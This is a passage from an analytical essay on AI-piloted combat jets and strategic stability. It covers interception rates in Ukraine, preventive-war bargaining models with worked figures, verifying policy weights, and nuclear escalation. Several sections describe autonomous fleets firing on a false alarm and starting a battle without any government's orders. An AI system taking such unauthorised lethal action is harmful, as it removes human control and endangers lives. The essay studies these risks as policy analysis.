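Ukraine still got better at shooting down the jet drones. It shot down 50 to 60 per cent of them in the summer, 66 per cent in October and 77.4 per cent in the week of 22–28 November (Muchitsch, 2026, *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*). That week it stopped 91 per cent of the slower drones, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. If the target is the 91 per cent rate for slower drones and the starting point was 55 per cent, Ukraine closed about three-fifths of the gap in four or five months.

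There was little further improvement the following week. LB.ua's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили близько 82 російських дронів* (2026) gives figures for 28 November to 4 December that again imply a rate of roughly 77 per cent. All these numbers come from Ukraine's armed forces, which have reasons to report success but also reported the bad summer.

Russia made up for much of its shrinking advantage by launching more drones. At the summer rates, between 1,140 and 1,425 of August's 2,850 jet drones would have got through. In late November, 255 got through in one week, a rate of about 1,090 a month. The two counts may define jet drones slightly differently. Still, a large improvement in the interception rate seems to have only slightly reduced the number that got through. A state that loses its software lead could also make up for it with more aircraft.

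Ukraine's response also depended heavily on aircraft and munitions, which software could not supply. F-16s, Mirages and MiG-29s shot down many of the drones, according to UNN's *Ukraine shoots down nearly 60% of Geran-4 jet drones*. Reuters reports that air-to-air missiles were running short, so pilots increasingly used their guns and risked flying into the debris. Denmark sent 50,000 rounds for the F-16s' cannon.

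Meanwhile, the contest between jammers and jam-resistant antennas continued. Many of the jet drones had 16-channel navigation antennas, which made them hard to jam. In September, Mukhina reported in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (2026) that 20-element antennas were due that month.

A lead can also end abruptly if it depends on someone else's equipment. Russia guided some long-range drones through Starlink, the American satellite internet service, until Ukraine restricted Russia's access in February 2026. Russian forces then looked for substitutes that would let them repeat their January results, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

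A country that is ahead in one area can still fall behind in another. Horowitz and two colleagues argued in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Council on Foreign Relations, 12 June 2026) that longer-range drones and more autonomy had helped Ukraine reverse Russia's recent gains. Three months later, the deputy commander of a Ukrainian corps complained that Ukraine had lost the initiative on jet drones.

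### How close the rivals are

The United States flew learned policies in a full-size fighter in December 2022. Sweden and Germany did so about two and a half years later, in 2025, when Helsing's Centaur flew Saab's Gripen E. The two companies had begun their project less than six months before the first flights, so the gap reflects their later start more than the difficulty of catching up.

Other countries have uncrewed jets, though a jet that can fly and shoot by itself does not necessarily have a learned combat policy. Turkey's Kızılelma destroyed a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile in November 2025. Australia's MQ-28, which Boeing developed there, did the same with an AIM-120 in December. Both shots came before the American FQ-44A's inert test shot in 2026. Russia has flown a large uncrewed jet, the S-70, and shot one down over Ukraine in October 2024 after apparently losing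 control of it.

China matters most to the United States, and it has followed American work closely. Its air force was using opponents trained by machine learning in simulators by June 2021, ten months after the AlphaDogfight Trials. The paper about China's small-drone dogfight came out a month after the US military announced that AI had flown a modified F-16, as Chen noted in *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*. China paraded several new types of uncrewed combat jet through Beijing in September 2025, and Sun's simulator followed in August 2026.

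Chinese officials have said much less about whether a learned policy has flown one of their full-size fighters. This is weak evidence either way, because China usually reveals military projects late, and a parade shows that an aircraft exists but not what its software can do. China already builds its own stealth fighters and long-range missiles, the kind of hardware that Gilli and Gilli considered hardest to imitate. An American lead that rested only on a better combat policy would therefore be the kind that China could match fastest.

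## Why a sudden lead could provoke a war

Even a lead in the air that lasts only weeks can frighten a rival government, which might expect to lose a war during those weeks or to accept bad terms to avoid one. The size of the threat depends on how much control of the air improves the odds of winning the whole war. It does improve them, but probably by less than the lopsided losses in some air battles suggest.

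### What control of the air has won

In 1991 an American-led coalition took control of the sky over Iraq within days and bombed for more than five weeks. Its ground forces then drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 100 hours, and the coalition lost only about 240 of its 795,000 troops in the fighting. But the Iraqi army stayed in Kuwait until the ground attack, and thousands of its armoured vehicles survived the bombing.

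Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argued that the coalition's losses were so low because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as preparing poor positions and posting too few lookouts, and advanced weapons made the consequences severe. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he later surveyed theories of victory and found that they all relied on numbers, technology or force employment, meaning the way an army uses its troops and weapons. Biddle puts most weight on force employment. If he is right, control of the air is worth much less against an army that knows how to spread out and hide.

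In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to make it withdraw from Kosovo. NATO lost two crewed aircraft, but enemy fire killed none of its personnel. The Serbian army hid its vehicles, put out decoys and kept most of its strength, yet the government gave in before any NATO ground attack. This is probably the best example of coercion from the air, though the bombing wasn't the only reason Serbia gave in. By then NATO was discussing an invasion, Russia had stopped backing Serbia, and NATO had dropped its demand for free movement of its troops throughout the country.

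Robert Pape of the University of Chicago has argued since the 1990s that bombing coerces a government mainly by convincing it that its military plan will fail, and seldom by hurting its people. He wrote in *Israel's Futile Air War* (2025) that no country had ever both toppled a government and destroyed its main military power from the air alone. In 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader and several possible successors. *Why Trump Is About to Lose Control in Iran* (4 March 2026) reported that new leaders were carrying on the war with drones and missiles. The Stimson Center notes that people tend to unite under bombing, even those who fear and despise their rulers.

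However, overthrowing a government is the hardest thing to ask of an air force, and control of the air achieves more alongside an army. Deptula (2026), in *The Enduring Primacy of Air Superiority in Modern Warfare*, describes its benefits as freedom to attack and freedom from attack. An army that scatters to escape aircraft also gives up the initiative or becomes easier for enemy ground troops to defeat, according to *Tactical Air Power Theory*. Control of the air would probably matter most in a fight over an island, because an invasion fleet cannot hide in woods and villages as the Serbians did.

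A state can also win control of the air with hardly any air combat. *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*, from the American research institute CSIS, describes how Israel announced air superiority over Iran on the fourth day of their war in June 2025. Israeli agents had hidden drones and missiles inside Iran and used them against air defences from close range. Iran's old fighters never entered the fight, so a better combat policy would have added almost nothing.

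Russia had the better fighters over Ukraine in 2022, with superior radars and air-to-air missiles, and it struck more than 75 per cent of Ukraine's air defence sites in the first few days. But many of its missiles hit places that mobile launchers had already left, and by the ninth day Ukraine had recovered enough of its defences to end Russian control of the sky. Defense News' *Success denied* argues that Ukraine succeeded by keeping Russian aircraft at bay, without gaining air superiority. A state facing an enemy with better combat software could try to do the same.

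### Why the two sides may find no deal

War kills people and destroys property, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer to divide whatever they are arguing about the way a war would, without fighting. One reason they sometimes fight anyway, according to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), is that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the promises it made while it was weaker. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

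Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a disputed territory. Each values next year's share at d times this year's, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − d). The rising state would win a war fought this year with probability p₁, and a war fought in any later year with probability p₂. The winner keeps the whole prize for good. War has a one-time cost of cD for the declining state and cR for the rising state.

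If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − d) − cD

The rising state will want to buy it off. It can hand over the whole prize this year, but it cannot promise as much for later years. From next year it could get p₂/(1 − d) − cR by fighting, and it will not settle for less. Its best credible offer is therefore

1 + d[(1 − p₂)/(1 − d) + cR]

No deal prevents war if attacking is worth more than this offer. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

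d·p₂ − p₁ > (1 − d)(cD + d·cR)

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a more general condition, which produces this inequality when both sides bear a one-off cost. The last line of one of his worked cases leaves out the rising state's cost, but this makes no difference for the very patient states he was considering. Fearon's original version has only (1 − d)²·cD on the right, which makes war more likely. In his model, the rising state makes every demand, so it keeps everything the two sides save by staying at peace.

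Suppose the rising state's odds will go from 50 to 70 per cent in a year, d is 0.9, and the whole prize is worth 10. The left side of the inequality is then 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13. The table shows how the outcome depends on the cost of war.

| Cost of war to each side | Declining state's gain from attacking now | Rising state's best credible offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 3.93 | War |
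| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.15 | War |
| 1 | 4 | 4.6 | A deal is possible |
| 5 | 0 | 8.2 | A deal is possible |

The dividing line is a loss of about 0.68 for each state, or roughly two-thirds of the prize's yearly value. Above it, attacking is less attractive, and the rising state can promise more because it too would lose heavily by fighting later. A nuclear war would destroy far more than almost any prize is worth. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, also considers it highly unlikely that the missile submarines able to retaliate after a first strike will become vulnerable in the coming decades.

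The losses a state expects from a war help deter it from fighting. Uncrewed jets could weaken that deterrent as well as change the odds of winning, because a state that can fight without losing pilots may expect to suffer less.

Fearon points out that the declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could act more freely in the Balkans. Even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint, nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

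### Fast shifts and short leads

A slow shift is much less dangerous than a fast one. If the same 20-point rise took five years, at 4 points a year, the left side of the inequality would be negative every year (0.9 × 0.54 − 0.5 = −0.014 in the first), so the rising state could always concede enough to avoid war, even if war cost nothing. If the rise came overnight, it would have no time to concede anything beforehand. The declining state would lose 20 per cent of a prize worth 10, so it would gain from war if fighting cost the two sides less than 2 in total, or 1 each.

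Copied software is closer to the overnight case, since an air force can update several hundred jets within days of getting it. But it is unlikely to raise a state's odds of winning a war by 20 points. Suppose that better software raises a state's chance of winning control of the air from 50 to 80 per cent. Suppose also that the state wins 65 per cent of wars in which it controls the air and 35 per cent of those in which it doesn't. Its overall odds go from 50 to 59 per cent (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35). If that rise took a year, war would be worthwhile only if each side's losses were less than about 0.16. If it came overnight, the limit would be 0.45.

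These figures are invented, but they show how much smaller a lead can be in the war than in the air battle. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, which could shift the odds much further than a program that flies jets. Levy, in *Preventive War*, writes that limited shifts in power are most likely to trigger an attack when they cross an important threshold, above all the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 to prevent that. A combat policy that wins somewhat more often than last month's does not cross a threshold of this kind.

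The model also assumes that the shift lasts, but a software lead might disappear within weeks or a few months. Even a brief lead would still be as dangerous to the rival as a permanent one if the leader could win a decisive war before the rival caught up.

A brief lead also gives the leader a reason to attack. Suppose its odds of winning have reached 70 per cent and will fall back to 50 per cent next year. It is now the declining state, and its rival's odds are about to rise from 30 to 50 per cent. The same inequality gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15, so the leader attacks if war costs each side less than about 0.79. The limit for its rival a year earlier was lower, at 0.68, so with these figures a government that knows its software lead is temporary has more reason to start a war than a rival that sees the lead coming.

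### What a preventive war would have to destroy

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this explanation of war is incomplete because it doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection is especially hard to answer when the lead comes from software. Israel could set back Iraq's nuclear programme by destroying one reactor, but bombing a laboratory that trains combat policies would achieve little if copies of the weights were stored elsewhere and in every jet.

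An attacker would do better to destroy the jets, their missiles or the factories that make them. Replacing those takes months or years, and even the best combat software is useless without them. But this would mean a large war against a country with air defences and allies, and the prospect of heavier losses makes an attack less tempting.

Powell describes a different reason to fight, which is that arming forever to deter a rival may cost more than removing the threat once. Combat software is probably too cheap to create this pressure by itself, but having to keep up with a rival that keeps buying jets and missiles might create it.

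Fearon also suggests that a rising state can avoid war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Great powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Software would be unusually easy to share, because the leader could give its rival a copy and keep its own. But the rival could use the copy, as it could a stolen one, to train an adversarial policy. A leader that wanted to reassure its rival would do better to offer something else, such as keeping fewer missiles near the border.

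### Attacking on suspicion

The model assumes that both governments know the shift is coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines what happens when they don't. Most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in weapons. If a rival can see the investment, its threat to attack should deter the state from making it. If the investment is hidden, the state may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence of an investment.

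The figures from the table can show how little evidence it might need. Suppose the two states are equally strong and war would cost each of them 0.5. If there is no secret program, the suspicious state gets half the prize every year, worth 5 in total. If there is one, it gets half of this year's prize and then, bargaining from weakness, perhaps 30 per cent of each later one, worth 3.2 in total. Attacking now is worth 4.5 either way. If q is the chance that the program exists, attacking pays when

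4.5 > 5 − 1.8q

or when q is more than about 28 per cent.

If each side instead loses 1 by going to war, the suspicious state attacks only if it puts the chance above 56 per cent. But with losses of that size, the two sides could reach a deal when both saw the shift coming. A state that hides its program cannot offer compensation for it, so secrecy can cause a war that the two sides would otherwise have avoided.

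The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the obvious warning. The United States justified it largely by Iraq's suspected chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, but found no active ones. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors partly because their records of his forces could have helped his enemies. The political scientist David Lake responded to Debs and Monteiro's article about the war on the blog Duck of Minerva. He pointed out that in their model an investment improves the odds of victory only after a delay, which gives the rival time to attack.

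With combat software, this delay may be too short for a rival to act, because a fast update might reach the whole fleet in less than a week. No government could detect a training run, decide that it mattered and prepare for war in that time. The rival would have to act on a general suspicion, or would learn of the better software only by losing aircraft to it.

The jets arrive much more slowly than their software. If the United States has 500 CCAs by 2032, as it plans, its rivals will have watched the number grow for years. They will not know how good the software is, and cautious planners may assume the worst. The danger of a preventive war might therefore be greatest while a fleet is growing, even if no one has yet trained software good enough to justify the fear.

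### A strength that nobody believes in

A rival that does not notice the lead has no reason to start a preventive war, but its ignorance can still lead to war. Suppose the leader secretly has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the rival still believes the odds are even, and each side would lose 0.5 by fighting. The leader expects 6.5 from war (0.7 × 10 − 0.5). The rival expects 4.5, so it will give up at most 5.5 of the 10 at stake. Both have calculated correctly from what they believe, but the rival's best offer is less than the leader expects to gain by fighting.

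Fearon argues that Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 partly because Russian leaders thought Japan was too weak to attack, and so refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had much better intelligence about Russia's forces in the region, and knew more about how a decade of reform had improved its own army. It couldn't just announce its advantage, because the Russians would not have believed it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

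A state with an excellent combat policy would be in a similar position. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a secret military capability if they could replace it and if the adversary would have trouble countering it. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021), Austin Long compared such capabilities to a flaw in someone else's software, which may be very useful but can become worthless once the owner learns of it and changes a few lines of code.

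The United States tried both hiding and revealing an advantage when it hunted Soviet submarines in the Cold War. In the 1960s it could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret because it feared that the Soviet Union would respond. A spy, John Walker, and his associates gave the secret away, and the Soviet Union developed longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay in protected waters near home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered part of the ability and talked about it much more openly, because they had become confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quiet submarines even if it knew it needed them.

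A combat policy looks more like the first case. A rival might answer a new tactic within weeks, and an air force that relies on one main policy has nothing equally good to replace it, so it will probably keep what that policy can do secret. An air force with several good policies could reveal one and still have others to rely on, which is another reason to have more than one.

The leading state might also demonstrate what its software can do without revealing how it works. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that they worked while feeding it false information about the details. Software is harder to demonstrate this way, because a stealth aircraft at least looks unusual, while a jet flown by superb software looks the same as one flown by poor software. If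 the state announced its software's win rate against its own air force pilots, a rival could easily dismiss the figure as propaganda.

Appearances already mislead experts. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck and looked more formidable than American ships, which were better but kept their missiles inside the hull. Holmes also warns that a weapon kept completely secret may disappoint in war because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. An air force that saves its best policy for the first day of a war takes this risk.

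Long noted that an adversary shown a new capability during a crisis may back down, fix the weakness it has just learned about and return to the dispute two years later. With software, it might return in a month. Revealing better combat software would therefore be most useful if the leading state could quickly use its advantage to secure something lasting, such as a signed border agreement.

### What outsiders can check

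If secrecy makes war more likely, inspections might make it less so. Outsiders can count aircraft fairly well, because satellites can photograph them on runways and a factory that builds hundreds of jets is hard to hide. Radar can often detect test flights. Missiles are harder to count because an air force can keep thousands of them in ordinary storage bunkers. That would require inspectors on the ground.

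None of this reveals which weights a jet has loaded. An inspector could have the jet's computer calculate a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in it, and compare that with the code the government declared earlier. If the inspector could trust the computer to read the right file, a match would show that the file was the declared one, but not how well the policy fights. The air force could also load a different file minutes after the inspector left.

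Testing the policy's skill would require running it, perhaps in a simulator both sides had agreed on. But a rival able to run the policy could also train an adversarial policy against it, so an air force that allowed proper testing would help its rival defeat the policy. Solving this problem seems much harder than checking the file.

An agreement would therefore have to limit the hardware. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, allowed NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact 6,800 combat aircraft each and let inspectors visit bases to check. A similar limit today would have to include crewed fighters, since equipment like VENOM can put an F-16 under software control.

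A limit on jets and missiles also limits how much new software can surprise a rival, because even a perfect AI pilot runs out of missiles. The rival could plan for that limit without knowing anything about the software's weights.

A treaty that set equal limits on aircraft could still favour the side with better software, because it might prevent the other side from compensating with more aircraft. A state that feared its software was behind would have good reason to refuse. It might accept limits that left it free to build ground-based air defences, which cannot easily attack a distant country and did more than fighters to keep Russia out of Ukraine's sky.

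Notifications may be easier to agree on because they don't require either side to give up aircraft. The Vienna Document, a long-standing arrangement, calls for European states and their partners to announce large military exercises at least 42 days ahead. Two rivals could agree to give notice before moving more than a set number of combat jets to bases within range of each other. Satellites could be used to check this in most weather, and a move made without notice would warn the other side.

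Such warnings would be most useful if attacking first brings a large advantage, for instance by destroying jets on the ground. Fearon shows that this advantage can also make every peace agreement unreliable. If two states are disputing a prize worth 10, and striking first would raise either side's chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent, no agreement is safe unless the damage from a war would total at least 2 across both sides. Keeping most jets far from the border, and the rest in hardened shelters, would reduce the advantage of striking first, whatever software the jets were running.

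## Nuclear deterrence and escalation at machine speed

Winning control of the air is worth less if the loser can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Better combat software might decide who controls a strait or a disputed border, but the winner would have to be careful how far it pressed its advantage. A fast, one-sided air war could also make nuclear war more likely by leading the losing government to fear for its nuclear weapons, and so could a fight that uncrewed jets started without orders from any government.

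### What air superiority is worth against a nuclear power

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will run the greater risk. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but have had little success in making it do anything it strongly opposes.

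A small nuclear risk can outweigh a large military gain. In an earlier example, better software raised a state's chance of winning a war from 50 to 59 per cent. If winning is worth 10, that improvement is worth 0.9. If nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 10,000, an extra risk of about 1 in 11,000 cancels out the gain (0.9 / 10,000 = 0.00009). No government can estimate its risks that finely, so its decision depends largely on whether its leaders take a small nuclear risk seriously or ignore it.

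India and Pakistan fought the air battle of May 2025 although both have nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine had a partial effect. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the introduction to a set of journal articles, says that President Putin placed his nuclear forces on special alert early in the war, and that the Biden administration became more explicit about the limits of its military aid. But the aid continued, and Ukraine built its own long-range drones and cruise missiles to make up for what it did not receive.

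### Finding every launcher

Air superiority would matter far more if the winner could also remove the loser's ability to retaliate. The winner could try to destroy all the loser's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that leaders need to order a launch, or stop the missiles in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these reliable.

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, trucks that carry nuclear missiles, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the attacker's main risk is instead a single mistake, such as a type of decoy that fools the targeting software, complete success may be more likely, but a failure could leave dozens of launchers rather than one or two.

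Control of the air would help with this search. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres per hour could be up to 30 kilometres away when a long-range missile arrives half an hour later, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a jet overhead can hit it within two minutes, the area shrinks to about 13 square kilometres. Uncrewed jets could wait overhead without risking a pilot.

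In 1991, coalition aircraft controlled the sky over Iraq and hunted its mobile Scud missiles for weeks. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, found no firm proof that they had destroyed any mobile launchers. Israel did much better in June 2025 and said it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers. But an Iranian missile still killed four people in Beersheba on the last morning of the war, and it could have killed tens of thousands if it had carried a nuclear warhead.

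The defender's countermeasures can be cheap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention nets over roads, dummy trucks, and short moves at night or under cloud cover. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's.

Better fighter software would do almost nothing to help find missile submarines, each of which may carry as many as 200 warheads. Radar is of little use underwater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI might find faint traces of them by combining sonar with magnetic and satellite data, but a defender could confuse it by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

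Missile defence also has to deal with decoys in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal as large as Russia's.

A cyberattack on launch communications is harder to rule out, though an attacker could not test it on the real network without risking discovery. Even if it worked, it might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

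Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about what would happen if AI improved very quickly. A rival would notice thousands of new sensors in the ocean, but it might not notice software that made much better use of data the attacker already had. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could undermine mutual deterrence. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist expects AI to also help the side that is hiding, by making deception more effective.

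An attacker might also settle for destroying most of an enemy's missiles. Some strategists think this is worthwhile, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The more common academic view is that either loss would be bad enough to deter an attack. Software that could destroy 295 of 300 missiles would matter a great deal under the first view but little under the second. Destroying that many would take AI that can do much more than fly jets well.

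### Which states would automate their nuclear forces

A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons in an attack might automate part of their control. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that this fear is the main factor to watch, because the more confident a government is that it could retaliate, the less reason it has to accept the risks of unreliable AI. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate than the United States. Russia, which has weaker conventional forces than the United States, has already shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, a very long-range torpedo.

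Horowitz describes several ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. Software that watches for missile launches would have to be trained mostly on simulated attacks, and its operators might trust it too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who had learned to rely on the software might believe a similar false alarm. Better surveillance could make hidden weapons seem easier to find, and a faster conventional war could make leaders fear that they would lose before they had time to think.

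He also gives reasons to doubt that these dangers will arise. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control of nuclear launches. Software that recognised an attack sooner could give them more time to decide. Finding a launcher is much easier than hitting it after it has moved.

Which of these effects is stronger may depend on timing. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, which is the most dangerous stage. After some disappointments, they may trust it too little and ignore a useful warning. With experience, their trust should come closer to matching what the technology can do.

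Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces. Earlier nuclear history only partly supports his argument. The United States and Russia both have submarines that could retaliate after an attack, yet for decades both have also kept land-based missiles ready to launch before incoming warheads arrive. A secure deterrent has evidently not been enough to make them give up this risky practice. A government that feels secure in peacetime may also feel much less secure after a week of losing an air war.

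### Losing an air force in a week

A state that starts with 200 fighters and loses 20 per cent of those remaining each day would have about 42 left after a week (200 × 0.8⁷). If it lost 3 per cent a day, it would still have about 160, and its leaders would have time to change tactics, negotiate or ask allies for help.

Once a country has lost its fighters, enemy aircraft can attack radars, airfields and command posts across its territory. Some of these may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. *Emerging Technologies* points out that a government could mistake an attack on its conventional defences for an attempt to disable its nuclear weapons, especially early in a war. Even if the attacker intends to stop at the radars, the defender can't be sure of that.

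The frightened government could adopt launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors indicate an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion. It could also use pre-delegation, which lets commanders in the field launch without further orders. These measures protect against a surprise attack on the leadership, but they make mistakes more likely. If each person able to launch has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is 1 per cent with one leader and about 18 per cent with 20 commanders (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

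Conventional attacks have hit nuclear-capable forces without causing a nuclear war. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so it had little reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate. This fits Horowitz's argument.

Pakistan's position in May 2025 was more worrying. On the 10th, India struck several air bases, including one in Rawalpindi near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Pakistani military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but the defence minister later denied any meeting was planned. A ceasefire followed the same day. Pakistan still had most of its air force, and a government that had lost nearly all of its fighters would have had more reason to fear what came next.

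Horowitz notes that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so a rapid loss would not necessarily cause panic. But some of those plans involve using nuclear weapons. For much of the Cold War, NATO planned to use them if it could not stop a Soviet invasion by other means. If an air force collapsed in days, its government might reach that decision much sooner.

The winning side could lower the risk by programming every uncrewed jet not to enter or fire into the areas around nuclear sites. But the losing side could then move its remaining fighters and missile batteries into those areas, and the winner would have to either leave them alone or drop the restriction in the middle of the war.

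### Two fleets that respond to each other

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, described another route to war in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Two hostile fleets of autonomous aircraft patrol close together during a crisis. Either fleet could lose badly if it waited for the other to fire first, so both air forces program their aircraft to respond within seconds. One fleet's software then mistakes a glint of sunlight for a missile launch and fires. The other fires back, and the battle is well under way before a commander understands what has happened.

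Two rival air forces could not test together how their combat software would interact, because each would keep its own software secret. If every jet in a patrol runs the same software, they may all misclassify the same glint as a threat and fire.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the term "flash wars" for conflicts that escalate at machine speed. The term recalls the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of about 9 per cent in American share prices, much of it within minutes. A safeguard stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

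A clash in the air grows or dies out depending on how many shots each shot provokes. The table gives the total number of shots after one mistaken shot and ten rounds of response. If each round takes ten seconds, the exchange lasts less than two minutes.

| Average number of shots each shot provokes | Total shots |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 171 |

A small change in how readily the jets fire back can make the difference between a minor incident and a large battle. Fast software leaves people no time to calm things down, though it doesn't necessarily provoke more shots. The missile supply limits the number of shots, so 100 jets with two missiles each could fire at most 200.

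Training could make a policy more likely to shoot. Selmonaj and colleagues, for example, gave their simulated fighters points for kills but none for ending a confrontation peacefully. Those rewards suit a war, but in a crisis a policy trained on them would treat every nearby enemy as a target. An air force could add a penalty for firing first, or require a person to approve the first shot. Either would help prevent an accidental battle, but the air force might lose some jets if the enemy really was attacking.

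A two-minute clash would have to escalate much further to become a war. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the American research institute CNAS, acknowledges that few major wars have begun by accident. It argues that the risk of accidental war may be higher between the United States and China because both could gain a lot by striking first. Chinese missiles, for example, would do far more damage if they hit American aircraft on the ground and ships in port. After an unexplained air battle, each government might fear that the other was about to attack.

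A government would also have trouble convincing its rival that the battle was a mistake. Horowitz points out that a software malfunction is hard to prove, and the rival may suspect an excuse. CNAS adds that China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore military communication links, although there were recent signs of progress.

### Losses that kill nobody

Uncrewed aircraft could also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

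Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He had groups of national security professionals manage similar crises in which an enemy shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. The groups that lost a drone generally responded with less force. The similarity of the crises makes it easier to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard. But the players did not have to answer to real voters, and losing one surveillance drone is a much smaller provocation than losing a fleet of armed jets.

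Governments may also take more risks with uncrewed aircraft. If losing an uncrewed jet is a quarter as likely to cause a war as losing a crewed one, but uncrewed jets are lost six times as often, the total risk of war from these losses is one and a half times as high.

Mixed formations further weaken the case for restraint. The US Air Force plans to fly its CCAs alongside crewed fighters, so a battle between these formations would probably kill people. The loss of a drone can also lead to the loss of a crewed aircraft, as it did in February 2018. Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace and bombed the base in Syria that controlled it. Syrian air defences then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel responded with a much larger wave of strikes.

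### The stability–instability paradox

Nuclear weapons make an all-out war so dangerous that rivals may feel safer fighting small ones. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. In the Korean War, Soviet and American pilots fought each other for more than two years. The Soviet Union disguised its involvement, the United States chose not to publicise what it knew, and the fighting did not spread. *Emerging Technologies* suggests that Ukraine may be a more recent example, since Russia and the West have done each other serious harm while avoiding nuclear war.

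If this pattern holds, uncrewed jets would make limited air wars more common, because governments could fight them without losing pilots and would expect the other side's nuclear weapons to keep the war small. But James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen argued in *Revisiting the 'Stability–Instability Paradox' in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2024) that nuclear weapons do not reliably limit escalation. He used fictional scenarios to show how AI might turn a limited clash into a nuclear war that neither side intended.

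Johnson's scenarios illustrate how this could happen but don't show that it is likely. Still, the Korean War offers limited reassurance, because Moscow and Washington had time to decide what to hide and where to stop, while two autonomous fleets could finish a battle before either government made a decision.

### What players did in wargames

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame about a conventional conflict in which both people and machines made decisions. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. To show resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, much as a government might put its forces on alert. This could be dangerous in a real crisis, because the level of autonomy meant to frighten the enemy also makes an accident more likely.

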